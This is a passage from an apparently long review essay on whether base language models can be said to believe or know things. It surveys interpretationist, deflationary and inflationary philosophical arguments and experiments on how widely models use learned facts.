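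Predicting the next token isn't much of a desire. The party planner in Smallville pursued its goal by many different routes, whereas a base model only ever produces the next token and never tries to obtain documents that are easier to continue. This makes its beliefs harder to infer from its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that people can infer what a dog believes from what it does because they are fairly sure what dogs want. With language models they are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires, so many combinations fit the same behaviour. And when a model that only converses contradicts itself, it takes no further action that could reveal which statement it believed. For a base model, the training loss at least suggests what it might want, although a system trained to predict text need not want to predict it.

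Even with the desire fixed, the content of the beliefs remains uncertain. The model might believe that Kigali is the capital of Rwanda, or only that well-informed texts say so. Frankish discusses a similar choice for chatbots and suspects that the two descriptions pick out the same patterns, in which case an interpretationist need not choose between them. But for a base model, parsimony seems to favour beliefs about texts, since texts are all it processes. Beliefs about Rwanda are much easier to use, though. Someone predicting how the model will continue a new story about a drive from Burundi will think about roads and borders, not about what other texts say.

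### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald offer a different kind of argument for attributing beliefs and desires. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald use "bibliotechnism" for the view that models are technologies of this sort and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, any meaning in a model's text has to come from people. When a photocopier copies the name "Shakespeare" from a biography, the name refers to the poet only because the biographer used it that way.

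This view is compatible with models writing new sentences. A simple program might take the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564", swap in another name from its data, and print "Plato was born in 1564", a false sentence that perhaps nobody has written before. The new sentence still has a meaning, because the words come from people and the program reliably keeps the grammar of the original. If the wind happened to blow sand into the same letters, they would mean nothing. Lederman and Mahowald think that language models are more like the program than the wind. Models produce intelligible text because they learn from it, and they would produce gibberish if they were trained on gibberish.

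New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training text had called him that. In a more demanding task, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and then describes the picture using those names, so both the names and the things named are new. Lederman and Mahowald expect models to manage this, based on related experiments by other researchers.

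Lederman and Mahowald consider several ways the new names might still get their meaning from people. The human raters used in post-training might supply it, but models without that training also produce text that seems meaningful. The developers' intentions might supply it, as they do for a thermometer's readings. But then the same network would produce meaningful names if one team built it as a chatbot and meaningless ones if another built it to score sentences. The person who wrote the prompt might supply it, but a random process could have produced the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the most promising source. But if a species of frog evolved to make a croak that sounds like "rain" on nights before rain, the croak wouldn't be a word, even though people could learn about the weather from it.

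If the model has attitudes, the simple explanation is that it intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. On a standard theory, people introduce new names in the same way. The argument should apply to base models too, because Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that these models could do the task well enough without human feedback.

However, the model may never have settled on Robespierre. His ally Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was guillotined on the same day. A reader picks Robespierre as the best fit, but a program that writes one token at a time could have produced those sentences without having chosen between the two men. Researchers could test this by generating many continuations from the first few sentences. If some were about Saint-Just, it would be hard to maintain that the model had meant the name to refer to Robespierre from the start.

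Bibliotechnists can also accept that most model-written text has meaning but deny that these new names do, a response for which Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy. They claim only that the cases provide some evidence of attitudes. The earlier version of their paper explains how this can move someone who isn't convinced of interpretationism. Suppose Carol gives interpretationism a probability of 0.3. If it is true, she thinks that the new names raise the probability that models have attitudes from 0.5 to 0.8. If it is false, the probability stays at 0.1. Her overall probability then goes from

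0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22

to

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

These numbers are invented, but they show that the size of the change depends heavily on her initial confidence in interpretationism.

### Quasi-beliefs

Many philosophers have little confidence in interpretationism, which defines belief by how a system's behaviour can be interpreted. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes keeping the method without the theory by introducing a new term. He says a system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour is interpretable as believing that p, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. In the abstract for a lecture in May 2026, he describes the language models that people talk to as "at least quasi-agents", which leaves open whether they are more than that.

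The definition is useful when it doesn't matter whether the belief is real. A programmer who knows whether a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux or for Windows can predict which library the code will call without first deciding what belief is.

It remains unclear whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs, or even mental states. The definition also leaves open which scheme of interpretation is appropriate. The choice may be obvious for a chatbot, but it matters a great deal for a base model. Toby's remark is evidence that the model has a quasi-belief about Tanzania if the interpreter assumes the model wants to tell the truth, but not if the interpreter assumes it wants to continue the story. To count as knowledge, the quasi-belief would also have to be true.

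Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the terms useful but objects that using them avoids the interesting question of whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief, which philosophers will eventually have to answer. The objection is fair against anyone who treats the definition as an answer, but it applies less to a researcher who wants to know how a model will behave.

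### Thermostats and lookup tables

The most common objection to interpretationism is that it makes belief too easy to have. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that it attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Chalmers readily accepts that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, and says that a Roomba robot vacuum has them if it carries a map of the flat. Congdon adds that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might count as quasi-desiring to know more about its users.

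Dennett's further condition excludes some of these cases. As Lederman and Mahowald point out, someone who talked to ELIZA for an hour might sincerely think that it had beliefs, but would be wrong. A person who knows that ELIZA works from a table of stock replies can predict its answers better, including its mistakes. Interpretationism therefore doesn't imply that a system has beliefs whenever an observer thinks it does.

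The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of these behaviours and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food does group them together, which is what Bennett requires. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so saying that it wants 65 degrees groups together nothing that the mechanism doesn't already cover. A base model seems to meet the condition, because its answers about Rwanda occur in quizzes, letters and stories, and next-token prediction explains everything else the model writes as well as these answers.

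Oddly, though, a language model would fail Bennett's condition if researchers found one small circuit that explained all its answers about Rwanda and nothing else. Many people would take such a circuit as evidence that the model does have beliefs about Rwanda. Lederman and Mahowald's position seems better here. They see no reason to think that better explanations of a network's internals would show that models have no beliefs, just as a complete neuroscience wouldn't show that people have none.

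The philosopher Ned Block raised a more serious difficulty in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Their machine searches the list for one that begins with what the judge has typed so far, and prints the next line. It could reply sensibly for up to an hour, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

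The reply about ELIZA doesn't work for Block's machine. Knowing that ELIZA uses a table helps people predict its mistakes, but Block's machine makes none, and people could use its table to predict its responses only by searching it. Attributing beliefs to the machine would be by far the easiest way to predict what it will say, so a pure interpretationist has to accept that it has beliefs. A supplemented interpretationist can require that a system work out its responses instead of looking them up, but that concedes that inner workings matter.

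Interpretationists can also reply that nobody could build Block's machine. Even if only ten tokens were sensible at each step, there would be 10^100 possible texts of a hundred tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Pure interpretationism is still open to Block's objection, because it is meant to cover possible systems as well as actual ones. But the reply does show that a base model isn't Block's machine. A network with a few hundred billion weights can't store a reply to every text it might receive, so it has to reuse what it has learned across many texts. It may still have memorised particular sentences, which is why a single correct answer proves little.

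### Unstable answers and the word "quasi"

Even if the standard for belief is right, models may behave too erratically to meet it. Lederman and Mahowald reply that people also do things that beliefs don't explain, such as shivering and making slips of the tongue. Some errors even fit an interpretation of the model as having beliefs. If a model makes up the claim that a professor called Lu teaches at Harvard, an interpreter can predict that it will put her office in Cambridge. If the model constantly contradicted itself about Lu, attributing beliefs about her to it would no longer help predict what it says, and if it did so about everything, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs. Chalmers thinks current models have a consistent enough core to support many quasi-beliefs, though not in every domain. His claim is about models that people converse with, and extending it to base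 models would need separate support.

Congdon's more specific worry is that a model's quasi-beliefs reverse at once when a user tells it to play a villain. He takes this to show that they are predictions tied to a context, and that calling them psychological states isn't helpful. Simon Goldstein, in a comment on the blog pauldfr, suggests looking for beliefs in individual agents, roughly one per conversation, and not in the model as a whole. The villain is then a new believer, so there is no contradiction and nobody has changed their mind. But this makes it harder to say that the base model knows something. If each text has its own believer, the base model is only what those believers have in common, and "the base model knows p" can mean little more than that p is available to many of them.

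A final objection is that the prefix in "quasi-belief" suggests something that is nearly a belief, so people will expect it to have nearly all the usual consequences. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed will normally take another road, warn a friend, and be surprised to see a lorry crossing it. A model might do two of these and fail at the third for no reason that a human would recognise. The danger is real, but the definition justifies only the predictions that the behaviour supports. People also misuse the term when they say that models have quasi-beliefs *instead of* beliefs, since Chalmers leaves open whether they have both. It is safest to state where an attribution works, for example that attributing a quasi-belief about the Tarn Bridge's weight limit works in quizzes but not in route planning.

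## The theoretical case against: deflationary arguments and replies

Philosophers use "deflationary" for two different views. One is that language models have no mental states, so it is never right to say that a model knows or believes something. The other is that believing something takes less than people suppose, perhaps only a certain pattern of behaviour. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use "deflationism" only for the first view. They call its opposite inflationism, the view that at least some attributions of mental states to language models are accurate or appropriate. Someone could hold both deflationary views, but the less belief requires, the harder it is to show that models have no beliefs.

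### Predicting words and knowing facts

Shanahan argues against saying that language models literally know things, because a person who prompts a model is really asking which words are likely to come next. A good model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". The first answer is about the real world, the second is about a novel, and the third is hardly about anything. People have to keep these cases apart, but the model produces all three answers in the same way, by predicting likely words.

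Shanahan concludes that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and that treating them as the same is a category mistake. For example, someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle twinkle" without knowing any corresponding fact, because "Twinkle twinkle little" isn't a claim.

The nursery rhyme shows that these are different things to know, but not that a system that knows one must lack the other. A geography teacher is good at predicting how quiz answers continue because she knows geography. Whether a model's predictions depend on anything similar is a question about how the model works.

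Shanahan also argues that nothing has beliefs about the world unless it can update them in light of evidence from the world. If Alice doubts Bob's answer about Burundi, Bob can look at a map, ask someone, or in principle go there. A network on its own has no such access, so Shanahan concludes that its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to whether the sentences it predicts are true. This applies to post-trained networks as well as base models. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether a whole chat program built around the network has beliefs, but for a simple question-answering program his answer is still no.

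He is also cautious about systems that process images or act in the world. A model that describes pictures may say "dog" only because it has detected a kennel. If a robot offers to fetch a cup and then does so, its user has some reason to say it knew the cup was there, but he thinks a wise engineer might hesitate to say it understood the situation.

The demand for contact with the world is plausible for beliefs about cups, but less plausible for history, because nobody can go back and watch Queen Elizabeth die. A historian checks the date of her death by comparing texts, and training does something a little like this. A model that has picked up the wrong date from one page will have a higher loss on every page that gives the right one, so training will tend to correct it. If most of the pages were wrong, training would replace the right date with the wrong one just as readily. But a person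 who had read only those pages would have the same problem, and if the pages were right, most people would say that person knew the date.

### Shanahan's later view

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects some readers' interpretation of his earlier work, that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and therefore can't have beliefs. He regrets some of his earlier wording. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, he asks how people should use words, not what things ultimately are. When he says that models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for a model where it would be for a person.

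Shanahan thinks the word "believe" applies most naturally to creatures that find things out and then change what they do. If Alice asks Bob whether a pot is full of water, Bob can look in and tell her, which a simple chatbot can't do. But the word needs fewer caveats as developers add abilities, such as taking in images, retrieving web pages, running code, and controlling a robot or a character in a simulated world. Many current assistants do several of these things, so by his account people can say with less hesitation than in 2022 that these assistants believe things.

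A base model gains nothing from this. Shanahan calls the network alone "completely passive" and considers it misleading to speak of its beliefs, but reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in it. He had earlier compared this knowledge to that in an encyclopedia, though he allowed that a model may also encode everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia contains. But unlike a printed entry on Burundi, a model's information about Burundi can affect how a new story about a drive to Rwanda continues. The integration reading measures how widely such information affects what the model writes.

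### Words that nobody means

Shanahan also says that a simple chatbot has no communicative intent, meaning that it isn't trying to tell anyone anything. He takes this point from the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors, who in 2021 described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" and nicknamed such models "stochastic parrots". They argued that a model's text can't be based on any intention to communicate, because its training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", and that readers themselves supply any meaning they find in the text. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes the "haphazardly stitching" description but holds that current models are surely more than that.

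Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, turn this into an argument with two premises:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models can't have those intentions.

It follows that their outputs mean nothing. In support of the first premise, Hattangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that what she said is false, so her intention, not her listeners' interpretation, determines what "bat" meant. They think this holds for words generally, because any string of sounds or letters could mean something else in another possible language. The intentions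 needn't be conscious or easy to put into words.

Hattangadi and Schoubye's support for the second premise is weaker. They say that a network encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the text is about animals or cricket, so nothing inside it could settle which is meant. But the vector is the same only at the input. Successive layers of the network then refine it using the surrounding text, as Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Hattangadi and Schoubye also point out that a network of the same design can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and has no way to determine whether its numbers stand for words. But that is a fact about the design, from which we can't infer what a particular network has learned after training on text.

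They also imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of its writing were also the same, a model trained on it would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that models respond to statistics and not to meaning. But it is hard to change the meanings while keeping the statistics. If "bat" meant spoon, people would write about stirring soup with bats. For the example to work, people would have to write exactly the same sentences about quite different subjects. Perhaps they could, but then the example shows only that subjects that match in every detail can't be told apart from text alone.

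Other philosophers reject the first premise. Suppose Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano, and reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, even though she has no true beliefs about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model could refer to Peano in the same way, by picking up the name from people who use it. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark hasn't borrowed it. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Steffen Koch answers that a model's design can take the place of this intention, since developers build models to reproduce the patterns in their training text. Koch's answer suits base models particularly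 well, because they are trained only to reproduce those patterns.

Even if a model's outputs are meaningless, it doesn't follow that the model knows nothing. People can deny that a parrot's words mean anything and still think that its brain represents the world. Hattangadi and Schoubye add that any implicit beliefs models have are about which tokens go together. But this repeats Shanahan's distinction between words and facts, and it needs a separate argument.

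### Make-believe

People can learn from chatbots, which is puzzling if a chatbot's words mean nothing. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, explains this as a kind of make-believe. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the banana is a dagger within the play, even if the person who grew it never intended that. Similarly, on Mallory's view, a chatbot's text is literally meaningless, but users treat it as the speech of a fictional character.

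Mallory uses this to reinterpret a story about ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet soon after she started typing to it, she asked him to leave the room. He saw this as a sign of delusion. Mallory points out that if she had believed the program was intelligent, she would presumably also have believed that she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and that it was mainly interested in her personal relationships. She was more likely playing along and wanted privacy.

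Make-believe can convey real information. Someone who says the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot is pretending that Italy is a boot in order to say where the town is. People also treat a pocket calculator as if it answered their questions, and they learn the answers to sums from it because the marks on its screen reliably match the correct results. A Ouija board doesn't give them knowledge because nothing makes the letters it spells out match the facts.

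On this account, saying that a model "knew about the Roosevelt presidency" is also make-believe. People use the word "knew" as part of the pretense, but they can still learn from the model's output because it is reliable.

Mallory's main argument is that users must be either deluded on a huge scale or making believe, and that making believe is more plausible. This leaves out the possibility that users are right, in some modest sense of "says" and "knows". He excludes it because he accepts the arguments that chatbots' words are meaningless, so his fictionalism is only as convincing as those arguments.

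### When failures count against a capability

Grzankowski and colleagues start from the opposite presumption, that people should apply mental words to systems that seem to have minds unless they find a good reason not to. They reason that if a pen pal wrote coherent and interested letters for years, we could conclude that they had a mind without seeing them, and it would be arbitrary to change that conclusion only because the pen pal turned out to be a machine.

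One such reason would be that the system's successes are fragile. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's, the tutor will suspect cheating or memorised answers. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy:

1. If a model has a certain capability, it should do well on every type of task for which that capability is enough.
2. The model fails at some task of this type.
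3. Therefore, people should be less confident that it has the capability, which is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

They accept this form of reasoning but think people often apply it too quickly. A model may miscount the letter r in "strawberry" because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than separate letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People have blind spots too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although the Ark was Noah's. Some models made a similar mistake with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon says of the injured boy, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and the models gave it even when the text said the mother had died in the crash.

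How much a failure matters depends on how often a capable system would fail anyway. Suppose a tester starts with a probability of 0.5 that a model has some capability, and thinks that models with it fail a certain task 10% of the time and models without it 60% of the time. (These figures are invented.) After a failure, the probability drops to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

But if awkward wording makes even capable models fail half the time, the result is 0.25/0.55, or about 0.45, so the tester learns very little from the failure.

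With base models this happens often, because the opening text may call for a wrong answer or no answer. Suppose a model can use a fact in quizzes but not in route planning. On the robustness strategy, this fragility is a reason to doubt that the model knows the fact, while on the integration reading it only shows how far the knowledge extends.

### When a system's history counts against a mind

The other strategy that Grzankowski and colleagues discuss, which they call etiological, appeals to the causes of a model's behaviour, either how developers trained it or how it produces its output. Some proponents argue that mental states are superfluous because something else already explains the behaviour. Others argue that the model has no mental states at all.

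| | Mental states are superfluous | Mental states are ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Based on training | Models describe conscious experiences because people's descriptions of them are in the training text. | Coherent text is a sign of understanding only in those who learned language by working out what other speakers meant. Models learned by predicting words. |
| Based on mechanism | Apparent assertions are successful next-token predictions, so there is no need to add beliefs. | Outputs come from multiplying matrices, which is a disembodied process, and only something with a body can feel pain. |

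To rule out mental states in models, a critic has to show both that some condition, such as having a body, is necessary for mental states and that models don't meet it. Grzankowski and colleagues think critics have rarely shown either. For example, Bender and her co-authors deny that a model represents its readers' states of mind, but learning to predict what people write might well involve learning to represent what they want and think.

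Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for claiming that mental states are superfluous. A rival explanation must compete with the one that appeals to mental states, so that anyone who accepts one has to reject the other. It must also be better, for instance because it assumes fewer things.

Saying that a model "only predicts the next token" doesn't obviously rule out saying that it knows something. A biologist can explain why Bob reached for a glass by describing his nerves, Alice can explain it by saying that he was thirsty, and both can be right. Similarly, completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both next-token prediction and a logic problem. Anyone who thinks that the two kinds of explanation conflict for models has to explain why they don't conflict for people.

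Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from a model's training objective that the model only predicts tokens. They say this inference rests on two mistakes. The first is forgetting that post-training optimises models for more than prediction, a point that doesn't apply to base models. The second is treating the training objective as a full description of what the system does, a mistake people can also make about base models.

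Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, object to the word "just" in the claim that language models just predict text. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. They also consider a more careful critic, who says that text prediction explains everything a model does. They reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the critic admits that the model understands them, and if it doesn't, the critic has assumed what needed proving. This reply is too quick, because ELIZA's rules do explain everything it printed, and Cappelen and Dever agree that it had no beliefs. The explanation is convincing in ELIZA's case because the rules are simple and determine exactly what it will print.

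"It predicts the next token" isn't an explanation of that kind, so it has trouble with the second condition. It assumes less, but this matters only if the two explanations are otherwise equally good. Grzankowski and colleagues object that the token-prediction explanation would fit any output. Suppose a model correctly answers a question about a story in which Sally doesn't know that Anne has moved her marble. If the model did so because it can keep track of what people believe, it should also do well with other stories about mistaken beliefs. If we know only that it predicts tokens, we can't say whether it will. A critic could add that the model only matches surface patterns, and so predict that it will fail when the story changes, but that further claim needs its own evidence.

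The prediction explanation deserves a little more credit for base models. It correctly leads us to expect that a base model will continue a flat-earth pamphlet with more falsehoods, which we wouldn't expect if we were told only that the model knows the shape of the Earth. But neither it nor the design stance shows where the model's information is patchy. To predict a base model well, we need both the prediction explanation and the one that appeals to the model's knowledge, so they can hardly be rivals.

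Sometimes a model's training history does undermine the mental explanation of its output. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this is plausible for reports of conscious experience, which a model could produce just because people write such things. The same goes for some signs of confusion. If a base model writes "I'm not sure", this is poor evidence that it is undecided, since the phrase is common in the text it learned from.

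### Modest inflationism

After answering these arguments, Grzankowski and colleagues defend a view they call modest inflationism. They think people's widespread use of mental words for language models is some evidence of what those words mean. Similarly, the everyday use of "plant" helps biologists decide which natural group the word refers to, even though kelp, which people often call a plant, turns out not to belong to it. Such evidence can be overturned, and it supports attributing only undemanding states, such as belief, desire and knowledge, not consciousness or moral agency.

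They use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of belief as an example of an undemanding one. On this account, to believe that it is raining is to have an internal state that has that content and affects behaviour as beliefs do. They call such a state an F-belief, and don't claim that this account fully describes human belief. They argue that a model with F-beliefs would have something simpler than most human beliefs but still mental.

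This last step is the most doubtful. Shanahan could agree that a model has an internal state with the right content and effects and still think "belief" is the wrong word for it. Grzankowski and colleagues say that F-belief is a real mental kind and not an arbitrary definition, but they give little argument for this. Conversation alone also can't show that a model has such states, so researchers have to look inside the network.

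Their discussion is also about assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The replies to the etiological arguments mostly apply to base models too, because they concern what follows from how a system is trained. The argument from everyday habit applies much less well, because few people outside research ever use a base model, so there is hardly any everyday habit of describing one.

### The wholesale defence

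Cappelen and Dever go much further, arguing that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that believes, knows and wants things and makes plans. They start from something anyone can observe: when asked for the capital of France, ChatGPT understands the question and answers it. They then reason that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, actions require intentions, and intentions involve goals.

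They offer these connections as strong evidence, not as definitions, so they can set aside imaginary machines that behave like people but have no minds. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife, that is good evidence that he is the murderer, even though there could be an innocent explanation. But one of the connections is open to question even as evidence. Most people asked about Kate, the student who panics in her exam, said that she knew the date, but most didn't say that she believed it.

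Most critics would reject the initial observation that language models answer questions. Cappelen and Dever reply that people detect minds with well over 99% accuracy, and hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine. Even ELIZA, they argue, didn't fool anyone for long. A vice-president who mistook it for a colleague lost patience after four replies. Many people have now used language models at length and judge that the models answer their questions, so Cappelen and Dever conclude that we should believe this unless there is strong evidence against it.

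The best objection appears in one of their own footnotes. People may be detecting something that normally accompanies a mind rather than the mind itself. If they judge by fluent conversation, for example, their method would have been almost perfectly reliable until recently, because only people could converse fluently. But that record is weak evidence that the method works on a machine built to produce fluent text, which could do so without a mind.

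Cappelen and Dever reply that people don't seem to judge minds by outward form, since they attribute minds to strange creatures in fiction. However, a writer can decide that a fictional creature has a mind, and many such creatures talk. The reply shows at most that people don't look for a human body. It leaves open whether they can recognise a mind without being swayed by fluent language, which is the point in dispute.

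The argument doesn't apply to a base model. If one responded to a request for the causes of the First World War with a piece of a homework-help website, nobody would say it had understood and answered the question.

### Making belief less demanding

All these arguments leave open how much belief requires. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, compares believing something to having a personality trait. On his view, being an extravert is just tending to act, feel and think as extraverts do, whatever happens in the brain to produce this. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous likewise tends to say so when asked, refuse to wear them, recoil at the sight of them, and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. Schwitzgebel holds that the belief is nothing more than this pattern of tendencies. He thinks that if an alien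 had the same tendencies but a completely different kind of brain, we would want a word for what it has in common with us, and that "belief" already is that word.

His version of superficialism is demanding in one way, because the pattern includes conscious experiences such as surprise and doubt. Something with no experiences would be at best a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that, as far as they know, he has never argued that including experiences explains more than an account based only on behaviour and thinking. He does give the practical reason that we care what our friends feel as well as what they do. But this reason has little force for a base model, since an engineer who asks whether a model knows a bridge's weight limit doesn't usually care how the model feels about it.

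Schwitzgebel has a separate term for such cases. A system has a belief* (with an asterisk) if it has the right behavioural tendencies, and the thinking tendencies that can be defined through them, whether or not it is conscious. A language model has the belief* that P if:

- it consistently gives P, or something that fits with P, when asked directly;
- it often brings in P where P bears on something else it is writing;
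- it rarely denies P, or anything that plainly follows from P, or writes as if it didn't know it;
- it commonly combines P with its other beliefs* to reach obvious conclusions that matter to what it writes;
- it keeps these tendencies unless it meets new evidence against P.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. He judged that models of that time probably had no belief* about such matters, but probably did have the belief* that Paris is the capital of France. Models have improved a lot since then, so his verdict about the periodic table may well be out of date, but the conditions for belief* still apply.

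Taken literally, the conditions for belief* would exclude almost any base model, because a base model will deny that the Earth is round whenever the text calls for it. If testers use only texts whose supposed authors would know the answer, a base model can meet the conditions for some facts and not for others. Belief* then comes close to the integration reading, with stability as the main addition. A model that scored well on integration but dropped the fact at the first challenge wouldn't have the belief*.

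Krzysztof Posłajko gives another deflationary account of belief in *Unreal Beliefs* (2024). As Schwitzgebel reports it, Posłajko argues that people ordinarily think of beliefs as states stored inside a person that cause actions. When they say that Alice took an umbrella because she believed it would rain, they suppose that such a state caused her to take it. If no robust states of this kind exist, the ordinary idea of belief is misleading and needs revising. Posłajko calls his view anti-realism, but he still holds that beliefs exist and that statements about them can be true and useful. Schwitzgebel replies that "because" needn't refer to a stored cause, since a glass can break because it was fragile even though fragility isn't a part inside the glass.

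Their disagreement affects what evidence matters for a base model. If ordinary talk of belief implies stored inner causes, researchers need to look for such causes in the network, but if it only describes patterns of behaviour, good behavioural tests are enough.

Posłajko mentions artificial systems only in passing, but Schwitzgebel thinks Posłajko should welcome belief*. On an anti-realist view, there is no fact about what belief really is apart from how people use the word, so people may extend the term to machines if that proves useful.

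## Training experiments: how widely a learned fact can be used

How widely a base model can use what it has read largely determines whether it is useful to say that the model believes or knows something. Researchers can measure this best when they control or can check what the model has read. They train a model on documents they have written about something that appears nowhere else, or search a model's whole training text for a fact, and then test where the fact affects what the model writes. The Tarn Bridge example was an imagined test of this kind. Real tests bear more directly on the integration reading than any other kind of evidence.

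### Reversed, reworded and chained facts

Early experiments found that models could often use a fact only in the form in which they had read it. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse". After training on sentences of the form "A is B", a model could get from A to B but did no better than chance when given B and asked for A. Similarly, well-known chatbots could often name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but were much worse at naming Pfeiffer's son. Models could easily reverse a sentence that was in the prompt, so the problem was in how training had stored the fact. Other researchers have since removed much of the problem by also training on reversed copies of the text. Because this trains the model on both directions, it doesn't show that a model can work out one from the other.

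In their series "Physics of Language Models", Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. A model trained on only one wording of each biography could recite the biographies but couldn't answer questions about them, even after training on questions about other people. Models trained on several wordings could answer most of the questions. A model can therefore reach a very low training loss on facts while integrating almost none of them. Later work on much larger models, described below, also found that models can use a claim more widely when they learn it from varied text.

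Varied wording also helps a model retain facts. Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) describes an experiment by Hoyeon Chang and colleagues on Olmo, a model whose training text is public. They restarted its training from early, middle and late points, and inserted new information about every 100 steps. The model's confidence in the information jumped each time, then slowly faded as training continued on other text. The model memorised exact repeats quickly but also forgot them quickly, and paraphrasing slowed the forgetting. A fact therefore has to appear often enough for the model to gain confidence in it faster than it loses it, which Ai2 calls crossing a "learnability threshold".

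Combining two facts is harder than recalling one. In 2024, Mikita Balesni, Tomasz Korbak and Owain Evans trained models on pairs of invented facts, such as who a person's spouse is and where that spouse was born. When asked where the person's spouse was born, the models did no better than chance if they had to answer at once, but usually succeeded if they could write down the spouse's name first. The researchers later found, however, that models could combine an invented fact with one from their original training without writing anything down.

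### What a model keeps of what it reads

Invented facts don't show how much a model retains of ordinary text. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied this in *NanoKnow* using nanochat, a family of small models trained on a public collection of educational web pages. They took about 14,000 questions, some from Google searches and some based on Wikipedia. For each question, they retrieved the 100 most relevant pages from the collection, searched them for the exact words of the answer, and had a language model check that the passage answered the question. The check was needed because a page can contain those words by coincidence, as when a page about Icelandic musicians mentioned Rihanna, the answer to a question about a Justin Bieber song. The researchers found supporting text for 66% of the Google questions and 71% of the Wikipedia ones.

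A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters answered 20% of the supported Google questions correctly, compared with 0.8% of the unsupported ones. Its correct answers therefore came almost entirely from its training data, but it still missed four out of five questions whose answers were in that data. Models with 561 million parameters got less than 1% of the supported questions exactly right, despite training on the same collection. In the larger models, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found on more than fifty pages as for those found on one to five.

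The gap between supported and unsupported questions is probably a little misleading, because some unsupported questions would be hard for anyone. One asks who won "last year's" women's college basketball championship, without saying which year. Gu and colleagues also tested only direct recall, so a fact that a model failed to recall might still have affected its other answers.

Information about one subject is often spread over many documents. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could bring it together. They generated diaries for 1,000 to 64,000 invented people. Each diary had one to eight numbered entries containing random details such as the time of day. They trained models on all the entries and, for 90% of the diarists, on examples of reciting the whole diary. Then they asked the models for the diaries of the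 remaining 10%. An answer counted as correct only if it reproduced every entry exactly and added none.

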